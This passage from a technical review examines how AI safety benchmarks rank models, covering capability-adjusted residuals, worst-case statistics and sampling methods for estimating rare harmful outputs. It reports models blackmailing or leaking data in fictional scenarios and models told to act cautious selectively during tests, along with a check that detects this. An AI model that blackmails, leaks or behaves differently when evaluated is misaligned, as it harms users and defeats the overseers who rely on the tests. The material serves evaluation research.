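The first three correlations are from Ren and colleagues, the next two from Wang and colleagues, and the last from *PropensityBench*. The adjustment removes most of the variation in what models can do, but much less of the variation in how they tend to act. The severity of a failure probably depends heavily on what a model can do, so the adjustment is most likely to cause problems where failures would be most severe.

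A high residual therefore means that a model is safer than expected for its capability. This helps a researcher compare training methods, just as alpha helps an investor compare fund managers. But the investor also bears losses that come from the market, and a model's users are exposed to all of its failures, including those its capability predicts.

### The AI counterpart of return smoothing

Return smoothing can inflate a fund's Sharpe ratio and alpha, but it does not inflate a residualized safety score, because that score is not divided by volatility and does not follow one model over time. If a developer spread a model's failures more evenly across prompts without changing their total number, the model's average score and residual would stay the same.

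The nearest equivalent in AI testing is averaging over runs, prompts or benchmarks, which hides variation but does not raise the score. If one model has a 3% chance of failing on each of 1,000 prompts, and another always fails on the same 30 and never on the rest, both average 0.97. But anyone who discovers one of those 30 prompts can use it to make the second model fail every time.

Averages over different kinds of tests hide weak areas in the same way. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reports a mean safety score of 73.2% across ten areas, with a standard deviation of 26 points. The six best models all averaged above 83%, but each gave safe responses less than half the time on privacy and impersonation.

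Some testers run each prompt several times and record only the most common result. This majority voting hides variation between runs, and it can also raise a model's score. With five runs per prompt, the model with random failures would improve from 0.97 to 0.9997, while the model with 30 fixed failures would stay at 0.97. In Kim and colleagues' arithmetic tests, voting filtered out random errors and left the systematic ones. On one template, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7.

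*The Instability of Safety* (2025) used the majority result of 20 runs to decide whether Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, handled a prompt safely. A single run agreed with that majority 92.5% of the time, and three runs raised the agreement to 95%. A majority vote is a sensible way to find a model's usual response, but it would count a prompt as safe even if the model refused 19 times and complied once. If B's severe failure occurs at random, a majority vote would almost never record it. Such failures still matter because a user normally gets only one response, and an agent can do severe damage by deleting a database once.

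### When the average gives the right ranking

Expected harm equals the failure rate times the average harm per failure, so ranking models by failure rate is correct if the average harm per failure is similar across them. B fails about 25% less often than A. B would be safer if its average failure did less than about a third more harm than A's, but in the example it does 4.3 times as much.

The average harm per failure will be similar for both models if rare and common failures have the same cause. Suppose that one failure in 3,000 is severe for both models, perhaps because severe and mild failures both come from misreading instructions. B still fails severely once in 100,000 uses, but A now does so once in 75,000. B's expected harm is 0.13 and A's is 0.17, so B's higher rank is correct. Training that makes misreadings less common would reduce both kinds of failure, and an inexpensive test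 of mild failures would then track the severe ones.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) provides some evidence that the frequency and severity of unsafe responses can fall together. It describes training models to give as much help as is safe, instead of choosing between full compliance and refusal. Compared with models trained to refuse, these models produced unsafe responses less often, and the unsafe responses that remained were less harmful on a four-level scale. The highest level covers any harm of at least moderate severity that is likely to occur, so the result applies to fairly ordinary failures and may not extend to a catastrophe that happens once in 100,000 uses.

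Limiting what a model can do also makes its average score a better guide. If B only drafts emails that a person checks before sending, its worst failure may be no more than 100 times as bad as a mild one. Its expected harm is then 0.031, below A's 0.04. If B can send them itself and change the company's records, it could again be the more dangerous model at the same failure rates.

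## Benchmark data: how averages, residuals and tail statistics rank the same models

Models A and B are imaginary. In published benchmark results for real models, replacing the average with a residual or a statistic of the worst cases has so far mostly made small changes to the ranking. One reason is that most safety tests record little about how bad a failure was.

### What the tests record

Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguish levels of severity. Most of those 36 either base the levels on the developers' judgment or a language model's labels, or give no reason for them.

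Yu and colleagues also sorted the benchmarks by the kind of risk they cover. They found that 170 test for familiar risks, mostly with fixed prompts, and 33 search for new forms of risks that researchers already expect. Five cover problems that are well documented elsewhere in machine learning but rarely appear in safety tests. Only two look for failures that nobody anticipated, so an unforeseen catastrophe would fall outside nearly all of the benchmarks.

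Even without severity levels, a tester can weight failures by how often users make each kind of request. The last section did this for two categories of request to Claude 3 Haiku, and Yu and colleagues give figures for four:

| Category | Share refused | Share of real queries | Unrefused requests per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
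| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,014 |

(The last column uses the paper's formula, but two figures in the paper's table don't match it.) The model refuses requests for violence least often, but it lets through about six times as many requests for sexual content. Weighting by frequency also gives rare categories less influence on the score, and these may include the most harmful ones.

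Pass/fail grading can also hide a serious failure that is already in the data. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the actions of AI agents under attack on a severity scale, where level 0 means no consequential action. A filter on the agent's tools cut the attack success rate to zero, but in one episode (2% of the total) the agent still reached level 4 through a different channel. Without a defense, GPT-4o mini had an attack success rate of 48%, but 70% of its episodes reached level 3 or higher. The other three models stayed at level 0, so both measures ranked the four models the same way.

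*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends reporting severity, degree of compliance, the resources an attacker needs and sensitivity to test settings separately, because a single success rate combines all four.

### What a safety average measures

Adjusting an average for capability makes most sense if the average measures one thing. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, examined this with a method from educational and psychological testing. They gave up to 192 chat models the 5,255 prompts of eight safety benchmarks, recorded one response to each, and fitted this formula:

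$$P(x_{mj}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_m-b_j)}}$$

The left side is the probability that model $m$ gives the response the benchmark rewards on prompt $j$, and $\theta_m$ is the model's underlying ability on that benchmark. The difficulty $b_j$ is the ability at which a model passes half the time, and the discrimination $a_j$ measures how sharply the pass rate rises around that point.

The researchers estimated a separate ability for each benchmark and looked for common traits behind the results of 134 models. A single trait explained 47% of the variance, and three explained 77%. They called these three traits refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01.

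Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. A model can therefore raise its score on the first two by refusing more requests of every kind. Subtracting the score predicted from capability would not remove that gain unless more capable models also refused more.

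Two models with similar averages can also fail on quite different prompts. Among the 8,911 pairs of models, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found 41 that a 40-prompt test could not tell apart on any benchmark. The models in those pairs still typically disagreed on 1,052 of the 5,067 prompts that remained after cleaning. If some of those prompts represent much worse harms than others, it is hard to tell from equal averages which model is safer.

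The same method can shorten a benchmark, and about ten well-chosen prompts were enough to estimate some of the full scores. But choosing prompts this way makes rare failures harder to find. The information a prompt provides is $a_j^2P(1-P)$, where $a_j$ is the prompt's discrimination and $P$ is the chance of passing, so a prompt with a 50% pass rate is about 250 times as informative as one with a 99.9% pass rate and the same discrimination. The researchers also dropped every prompt on which all models got the same result. This is sensible for estimating an average, but a rare failure would come from the prompts that nearly every model passes. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) notes that many safety scores are bunched near the top of the scale, so such prompts are common.

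The pattern of a model's answers can reveal behavior that its average score does not. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be extra cautious during a test, either on every prompt or only in selected cases. Selective caution raised estimated ability by only 0.24 to 0.35 units, compared with 1.69 for caution throughout. Yet a check for unlikely combinations of passes and failures caught 80% to 100% of the selective runs, with a false alarm rate of 10%. Like the tests for smoothed fund returns, this check detects an odd record but does not measure the size of a hidden danger. The researchers did not try it on models trained to evade it.

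### How stable the residuals are

Wang and colleagues provide the most detailed data on capability-adjusted scores. They tested up to 22 models from nine developers, all released in 2024 or 2025, and measured capability with 500 MMLU questions and 198 GPQA questions. Three safety benchmarks had enough coverage to analyze. R-Judge tests whether a model recognizes unsafe behavior in records of agents' actions. InjecAgent tests whether an agent resists instructions hidden in the data its tools return, and AgentHarm gives agents 44 harmful tasks.

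They then asked whether each benchmark's residual ranks predicted three other outcomes: success on 40 customer-service tasks, avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and resisting jailbreak templates.

| | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, unadjusted | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
| R-Judge, adjusted | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
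| InjecAgent, adjusted | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm, adjusted | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

Only one of the correlations for adjusted scores, the +0.72, is clearly different from zero. Its 95% interval, from resampling developers, runs from 0.17 to 0.97. Two models had no valid AgentHarm result, and if both had scored 0.90, the correlation would drop to 0.46 with an interval that includes zero. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, which can make a weak model look safer than it is. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the least capable models in the panel, has the best AgentHarm score.

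No adjusted safety score had a detectable correlation with task success. This is only weak evidence that they are unrelated, because the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more.

The +0.13 matters most for hidden tail risk. Models that refused more harmful tasks than their capability predicted were not detectably better at avoiding blackmail and leaks. A good residual on one kind of test may not carry over to another, although with 19 models a moderate link could easily go unnoticed. The blackmail scenarios also don't test for rare failures, since Mistral Large blackmailed or leaked in 85% of its decisions.

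Changing the scoring rule can reverse the sign of a correlation. Across 18 models, adjusted R-Judge scores correlated at +0.41 with avoiding blackmail and leaks when the score was the share of harmless records labeled harmless, and at −0.46 when it was the share of unsafe records labeled unsafe. Neither correlation is statistically significant. R-Judge's official score also gives 0.690 to a model that always answers "unsafe", which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results.

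Adding models to the panel can also change residuals. As the panel grew, the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks moved from −0.44 to −0.16 (see the first section), though the interval for the change, −0.25 to +0.78, includes zero. The correlation was +0.54 among the first six models that Wang and colleagues added and +0.01 among the next 13. In a regression on ranks without ties, the slope equals the correlation. At −0.44, the most capable of 21 models has a predicted safety rank 4.4 places below the middle, and at −0.16 only 1.6 places below. The change in slope alone would lower that model's residual by almost three places, with no change in its behavior.

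Fitting one line to all models also hides differences between developers. Among Anthropic's five models, the more capable ones tended to blackmail and leak less, with a correlation of +0.71 between capability and safety. Among Mistral's four, the correlation was −1.00. After the capability adjustment, differences between developers accounted for about half of the remaining variance in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and two thirds in resisting jailbreaks. This is consistent with residuals reflecting each developer's safety training, but Wang and colleagues caution that their data cannot establish the cause.

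The choice of prompts mattered much less. When Wang and colleagues resampled the prompts within each benchmark, the new rankings correlated with the originals at 0.97 or higher. A residual can therefore look precise when prompts are resampled and still depend heavily on the scoring rule and the other models in the panel.

Adjusting for capability changes the AgentHarm ranking very little in this panel of 18 models. Their published AgentHarm and GPQA scores have a correlation of only 0.16, and no model moves more than two places when ranked by its residual from a straight-line fit. OpenAI's o3-mini, which has the highest GPQA score, drops from fourth to sixth.

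Test conditions can have a much larger effect. In *PropensityBench*, which puts agents under pressures such as deadlines, o4-mini's rate of choosing harmful tools rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the tools had harmless-sounding names, even though they did the same thing and carried the same explicit warnings.

### Ranking models by their worst 5%

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, ranked models by CVaR, the average within the worst share of cases, and not just by the overall average. They gave 11 models 901 socially sensitive prompts and had three other AI models grade each response for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. (Some of the graders were also among the models tested or came from the same developers.) Each harm grade $h_i$ runs from 0 to 1, and the response's total is

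$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{4}\ln(1-h_i)$$

A response graded 0.5 on two dimensions and 0 on the others scores 1.39. The logarithm makes grades near 1 count for much more than moderate ones. The worst 5% of 901 responses is about 45.

| Model | Average | CVaR at 95% | Share of total harm from the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 | 42% |
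| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 | 3.87 | 35% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.59 | 3.90 | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 4.52 | 30% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.21 | 5.29 | 22% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.30 | 5.73 | 22% |
| Mistral Large | 1.32 | 5.99 | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.97 | 7.93 | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 | 19% |

In Abhishek and colleagues' data, CVaR differs by a factor of two only between models whose averages differ nearly threefold or more. The data therefore do not support their conclusion that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in their tails. The rankings by average and by CVaR are the same except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro swap places, and the confidence intervals for those two models' CVaRs overlap. The models in the paper's example of a changed decision, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek Chat, are in the same order on both measures.

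Across the 11 models, the average and CVaR have a correlation of 0.99, so the average predicts about 97% of the variance in CVaR. This is partly because the worst 5% of responses contribute between a fifth and a half of each model's total harm (last column of the table), so a model with a bad tail usually has a bad average too.

Switching from the average to CVaR reversed the order of one of the 55 pairs of models, while leaving out the Claude or the Gemini grader reversed three. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that the grader's setup also affected rankings on a different benchmark. It ranked six models under 12 wordings of the grader's instructions, and the rankings from any two wordings differed on average on slightly less than one of the 15 pairs. The safest and least safe models kept their places under nearly every wording.

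CVaR can add even less on a test that most models nearly always pass. If no more than 5% of responses do any harm, all the harm lies within the worst 5%, and

$$\text{CVaR}_{95} = \frac{\text{average harm}}{0.05}$$

CVaR is then 20 times the average harm and gives the same ranking. The imaginary models in the last section had average harms per use of 0.04 for A and 0.13 for B, so their true CVaRs are 0.8 and 2.6, and both measures correctly rank A as safer. But 99% of tests with 1,000 prompts would contain no severe failure from B. In those tests, B's measured CVaR would be about 0.6, and both measures would wrongly rank B as safer.

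### Comparing whole distributions

Choosing the worst 5%, and not the worst 1% or 10%, is somewhat arbitrary. Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, avoided the choice by borrowing stochastic dominance, a way of comparing investments, from finance and economics. Let $W_X(p)$ be model $X$'s average score within its worst share $p$ of responses, where higher scores are better. Model $X$ has second-order dominance over model $Y$ if

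$$W_X(p) \ge W_Y(p) \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

This compares the models' tail averages at every level, including their ordinary averages at $p = 1$. Anyone who prefers higher scores and dislikes risk would then choose $X$. First-order dominance is stricter because it requires $X$'s score to be at least as high as $Y$'s at every percentile.

Often neither model dominates. Suppose a steady model always scores 5, while an erratic one scores 6 on 90% of responses and 0 on the other 10%. The erratic model has the better average, 5.4, but a much worse tail. Nitsure and colleagues handle such cases by measuring how far $X$ falls short of dominance:

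$$\varepsilon(X,Y) = \frac{\int_0^1 \max\{0,\; pW_Y(p)-pW_X(p)\}^2\,dp}{\int_0^1 \{pW_Y(p)-pW_X(p)\}^2\,dp}$$

A value of 0 means $X$ dominates fully, and 1 means $Y$ does. With two models, $X$ ranks first if the value is below 0.5. Here the steady model gets 0.30, so it ranks first despite its lower average.

The relaxed test is no longer this cautious when failures are rare. It ranks the erratic model higher if that model scores 0 on fewer than about 9% of responses. At one failure in 100,000, the steady model's value is almost exactly 1, and the erratic model counts as dominant for practical purposes. Perfect data would not change this result, because a catastrophe can score no lower than 0 on this scale.

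The method Nitsure and colleagues use to combine several metrics has a related limit. It replaces each raw score with its percentile among all the models' responses, which puts the metrics on a common scale but discards the distances between scores. A failure 10,000 times as harmful as the next worst therefore gets only a slightly worse score.

They first applied their tests to 12 instruction-following models on 5,000 examples, scored with eight automatic metrics. Flan-T5, an open model, came sixth by mean win rate, a common leaderboard statistic that measures how often a model beats the others. It ranked close to last under both first- and second-order dominance. Win rates ignore the size of a defeat, so they can overrate a model that usually wins narrowly and sometimes loses badly. The comparison shows a weakness of win rates, but not necessarily of ordinary averages, which also take the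 size of defeats into account.

In a second experiment, five models each completed about 20,000 toxic and non-toxic prompts ten times, and software scored the toxicity of each completion. First- and second-order dominance gave the same ranking on the toxic and non-toxic prompts combined. Changing which text was scored had more effect. Falcon 40B was fourth when the software scored only the completions and second when it scored the prompt and completion together. MPT 30B was first and Llama 2 70B last in both cases.

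This sample is large enough to have an 86% chance of containing at least one failure of a kind that occurs once in 100,000 completions. But its size doesn't help much if the ranking method gives a single completion almost no weight.

### Do models with high residuals have worse tails?

No study published by late 2026 appears to have directly compared how averages, residuals and tail statistics rank the same models. Wang and colleagues calculate residuals but no tail statistic, and Abhishek and colleagues calculate tail statistics without adjusting for capability.

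*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) comes close to combining the two. Its users can choose between averaging all of a model's scores and averaging only its lowest score on each test item. They can then combine the resulting safety score $s$ with a capability score $c$, both out of 100:

$$\text{score}(w) = s^{1-w}(100-c)^w$$

A larger weight $w$ makes capability count for more. The formula treats capability as a source of danger, so for any $w$ above zero, a more capable model gets a lower score at the same level of safety. For example, at $w = 0.5$, a model with $s = 84$ and $c = 60$ gets 58, while one with $s = 74$ and $c = 20$ gets 77. A residual instead gives the more capable model extra credit if safety tends to fall as capability rises. The dashboard therefore does not excuse dangers that come with capability, but it also does not test whether a good adjusted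 average goes with a bad tail.

In *SHARP*, the average and the CVaR for the worst 5% are so closely correlated that adjusting both for capability would probably leave them closely correlated. If capability correlated at 0.7 with each, for instance, their residuals would still correlate at 0.97. A model with a better average than its capability predicts would then usually have a better tail than predicted too. This is mild, indirect evidence against the concern for common social harms such as biased answers.

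The benchmark data provide very little information about catastrophes. A failure with a one-in-a-million chance per response would appear in a test of 901 prompts about once in 1,100 tests. If it did appear, the grading scale would limit its effect, because the worst possible response, with the highest grade from every grader on every dimension, scores about 55. One such response would add 0.06 to a model's average and at most about 1.2 to its CVaR, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would still rank first on both.

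*SHARP* also records only one response to each prompt, so a prompt that produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts will almost always count as safe. Angell and colleagues point out that current safety evaluations focus on which prompts lead to harm and ignore the randomness of a model's answers.

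## Sampling experiments: measuring and forecasting rare failures

Query-level risk is the probability that a model's randomly sampled output for a particular prompt is harmful. Several recent experiments measure this risk even when it is very small, and some extrapolate it to the scale of real use.

### 10,000 answers to the same prompt

Angell and colleagues gave five small, safety-trained open models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. The requests contained no jailbreak wording. The researchers first recorded each model's greedy answer, produced by always choosing the most likely next word. They then drew 10,000 random answers to each request from each model, more than 15 million in all. Another AI model, the judge, graded each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the researchers counted grades of 0.75 and above as harmful.

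| Model | Prompts with a harmful greedy answer | Prompts with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each give five harmful answers under greedy decoding. If they were equally capable, they would also have the same capability-adjusted score. With repeated sampling, Llama gives harmful answers to fewer prompts than Qwen at first, but to more prompts after about 1,000 samples per prompt.

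This reversal does not mean that an average would rank the two models wrongly. The table counts prompts with at least one harmful answer, which is different from the average risk per answer. Suppose model L has a risk of 1 in 2,000 on 74% of prompts, model Q has a risk of 1 in 500 on 64%, and neither has any risk on the rest:

| Samples per prompt | L: prompts with a harmful answer | Q: prompts with a harmful answer |
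|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 29% | 55% |
| 4,000 | 64% | 64% |
| 10,000 | 74% | 64% |

L overtakes Q after about 4,000 samples, even though Q's average risk per answer stays about 3.5 times L's. The real models may follow a similar pattern. When Angell and colleagues drew 100 answers to each of 100 prompts, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the prompts and Qwen to 17%.

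The average risk determines how many harmful answers a model gives when each user asks once. An attacker who can repeat a prompt thousands of times would do better with a model like L, which will eventually answer more of the prompts. A greedy test measures neither risk well, because it covers only one of the many answers a model might give to each prompt.

### Importance sampling

Drawing 10,000 answers to every prompt is expensive, and it still misses most risks below 1 in 10,000. Importance sampling estimates a rare event's probability by sampling from a source where the event is common and reweighting the results. Angell and colleagues used a less safe variant of each model as the source. For every answer $x_i$ that the variant gives to prompt $c$, they calculated the probability of that exact answer under the original model, $p(x_i \mid c)$, and under the variant, $q(x_i \mid c)$. The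 estimated risk is

$$\hat Q(c) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i \mid c)}{q(x_i \mid c)}\, h(x_i)$$

where $k$ is the number of samples and $h(x_i)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The ratio $p/q$ is the answer's weight, and it corrects for the variant's greater tendency to produce harmful answers.

Suppose the variant gives a harmful answer 20% of the time, and these answers have an average weight of 0.0005. The original model's estimated risk is then 0.2 × 0.0005 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. A thousand samples from the variant would include about 200 harmful answers, while a thousand from the original model would have a 90% chance of including none.

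How many samples this saves depends on how much the weights vary. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the error into two parts:

$$\left(\frac{\text{standard error}}{\text{true risk}}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{k}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{D}{r}\right]$$

Here $r$ is the share of the variant's answers that are harmful (0.2 in the example), and $D$ is the variance of the harmful answers' weights divided by the square of their average. If all the harmful answers had the same weight, $D$ would be zero, and 1,000 samples would give a standard error of about 6% of the true risk. Ordinary sampling would need 2.5 million samples to match that.

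Real weights vary a great deal, and Angell and colleagues report reducing the number of samples needed by a factor of 10 to 20. They could estimate risks of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples. In the example, a 20-fold reduction would correspond to weights whose standard deviation is about ten times their average.

They checked their estimates against the 10,000 ordinary samples, which measure rare failures imprecisely. A risk of 1 in 1,000 produces about ten harmful answers in 10,000, and the 95% interval then runs from about 1 in 2,100 to 1 in 540. They also left out prompts with no harmful answer among the 10,000, so the comparison provides little evidence about the accuracy of their estimates for risks much below 1 in 10,000.

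The method also worked on harmless prompts that could lead models to flatter the user or invent facts. Importance sampling saved more samples for flattery, which was the rarer failure.

### How a precise estimate can be wrong

Importance sampling can also have a peso problem. Suppose a model's risk of 1 in 10,000 comes equally from blunt insults and from insults disguised as jokes. The variant produces blunt insults 20% of the time, but disguised ones only once in 10,000 samples. A blunt insult then has a weight of 0.00025, and a disguised one 0.5.

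A run of 500 samples has a 95% chance of containing no disguised insults. In that case, the estimate is about 1 in 20,000, half the true risk, and it looks precise because it rests on about 100 harmful answers with identical weights. If one disguised insult does appear, the estimate jumps to about ten times the true risk. The estimates are correct on average over many runs, but a tester who does only one will probably get an estimate that is too low.

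Yang and colleagues warn that checking the variation among observed weights cannot rule out this problem, because the failures with the largest weights are the most likely to be missing. A useful variant must therefore fail in all the ways the original model does, and in roughly the same proportions.

### Rarer events and cheaper estimates

To test estimates of much rarer events, Yang and colleagues needed to know the true probabilities. Measuring a risk of 1 in a billion to within 10% takes about 100 billion ordinary samples. They therefore mostly studied the probability that a model would use a particular word somewhere in its answer, which they could calculate accurately from the model's word-by-word predictions.

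The method creates a separate variant for each event, and it was tested on more than 300 events. For single words with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even after counting the compute used to train the variant. On GPT-2 Small, a very small model from 2019, 128 samples were enough to keep 95% of estimates within a factor of about 16 for events rarer than 1 in 10 million. That is precise enough to distinguish 1 in a million from 1 in a billion. But a particular word is much easier to define than harm, and the longest outputs had only 50 tokens (words or pieces of words).

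Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, also used a less safe variant, but extrapolated instead of reweighting. They blended the two models' predictions in different proportions and measured how often each blend complied with a harmful request. The logarithm of this rate fell in roughly a straight line as the original model's share increased. For example, if blends with 60%, 70% and 80% of the original complied 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the time, extending the line would give a rate of 1 in 100,000 for the original alone.

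Pernice and Aranguri tested their method on Qwen 3 4B, using prompts that had produced no compliance in 100 samples. The task was to separate prompts with at least one harmful answer in 100,000 samples from prompts with none. Their method matched ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer samples, and it beat importance sampling. The test measures only how well a method ranks prompts, so a method that overestimated every risk tenfold would score just as well. They also note that the straight line is an observed pattern that may not hold elsewhere.

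*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need a variant. It starts many answers at once and pauses at intervals to group them by the model's internal state or by how harmful they look so far. It copies answers in small groups and discards some in large ones, adjusting the weights so that each group keeps its total probability. For example, a partial answer with a weight of 1/1,000 might become 50 copies with a weight of 1/50,000 each. This directs more computation to unusual answers while keeping the estimate correct on average.

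They compared this with Angell and colleagues' method on Llama-3.1-8B, allowing each 1,024 samples and averaging over five runs:

| Prompt category | Rate in 10,000 ordinary samples | Importance sampling | Weighted ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 2.23% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 3.19% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 0.31% |

Importance sampling had errors of 31% to 129%, but this experiment was poorly suited to it. On the disinformation prompts, the less safe variant gave harmful answers only 2.3% of the time, slightly less often than the original model. The failures were also not especially rare. At a rate of 2.59%, 1,024 ordinary samples would contain about 27 harmful answers and give a relative standard error of about 19%.

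Liu and colleagues also tested a tiny story-writing model on a failure with a probability of about 1 in 80,000. The best versions of their method needed about half as many samples as ordinary sampling. Their estimates were within 1% to 4% of the reference rate, but that rate came from only about 13 failures in a million samples, so differences of a few percent mean little.

### Failures that cluster on a few inputs

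The methods described so far estimate the risk of a fixed prompt. Kim and colleagues, whose study of arithmetic problems was discussed earlier, used importance sampling to search across prompts. They wrote nine problem templates and created about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers.

Most failures came from a few of those versions. On a recipe problem, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures involved exactly one cup of water, because the model made a needless unit conversion. On another template, 81% of the failures by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, involved an area of 35, which the model repeatedly multiplied by 43 incorrectly.

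Kim and colleagues began by sampling all versions equally. Over ten rounds, they sampled more of the names and numbers that kept appearing in failures, and they weighted the results to correct for this. They always drew at least 10% of the final samples from the original even mix. This kept every weight at 10 or below, which limited how much an overlooked type of failure could distort the estimate.

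The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a single template, and it occurred only when Kim and colleagues took the majority answer from 16 attempts. With four attempts, the saving on the same template almost disappeared. Most savings across models and templates were between 1-fold and 17-fold, and the smallest came where failures were common and widely scattered. Kim and colleagues could report savings only where they had found enough failures to measure, so the results do not cover a model that never failed during the search.

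They argue that safety tests need the same precision. As an example, they cite an OpenAI model that broke the rules on 0.0559% of the company's safety tests, or more than 500 times per million prompts.

### From measured prompts to unseen ones

A developer cannot measure the risk of every prompt users will send, and small changes in wording can greatly change that risk. Angell and colleagues had xAI's Grok-3 write 25 ordinary rewordings each for 309 of their prompts. For a question about spreading hostility to foreigners, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated risk was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. Choosing the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the effect, but ordinary sampling confirmed that it was large. With 100 answers per prompt, the share of prompts that produced at least one harmful answer was 11% with the original wordings and 61% with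 the worst rewordings.

Measuring many prompts still makes it possible to predict the risk of new ones from the same source. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of measured prompts with a risk of at most $\tau$, then

$$P(\text{at least one of } n \text{ new prompts has a risk above } \tau) = 1 - F(\tau)^n$$

For instance, if 0.1% of the measured prompts have a risk above 10%, then 1,000 new prompts have a 63% chance of including at least one such prompt. Angell and colleagues used the results for 30% of their rewordings to accurately predict the results for the other 70%. But they split the rewordings at random, so most of the original questions probably appeared in both parts. This formula also cannot predict a risk higher than the highest one measured.

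Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and tails, offers a way to extrapolate beyond the worst case observed. Hydrologists use it to estimate the worst flood in a thousand years from a century of records. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, apply it to query-level risk in four steps:

1. Draw between 100 and 1,000 prompts from the same source as the prompts expected in use, and estimate the risk $p$ of each.
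2. Convert each risk to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with the risk but spreads out very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least that high: $\ln(\text{share}) = a\psi + b$.
4. Extend the line to a share of $1/n$ and convert the score there back to a risk. This is the forecast for the riskiest of $n$ prompts.

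The straight line comes from a theorem about maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, for which the line in step 3 is approximately straight at high scores. The forecast for the riskiest of $n$ prompts, $p_n$, then satisfies

$$-\ln p_n = K\,n^{-\gamma}$$

where $K$ and $\gamma$ are positive constants that depend on the fitted line. Suppose the riskiest 1% of prompts have a risk of at least $10^{-6}$ and the riskiest 0.1% have a risk of at least $10^{-5}$. Multiplying the number of prompts by ten has shrunk the exponent from 6 to 5, so each further tenfold increase shrinks it by another sixth:

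| Number of prompts | Forecast risk of the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 15,000 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 780 |

The same fit gives the share of prompts with a risk above some threshold, and the chance of at least one harmful answer when each prompt is asked once. If the prompts have risks $p_1, \dots, p_n$, that chance is $1 - \prod_i (1-p_i)$, which can be close to 1 even if no single prompt is very risky.

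### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before assistant training. For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. Errors are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low:

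| Forecast | Average error, line through the top ten | Average error, normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

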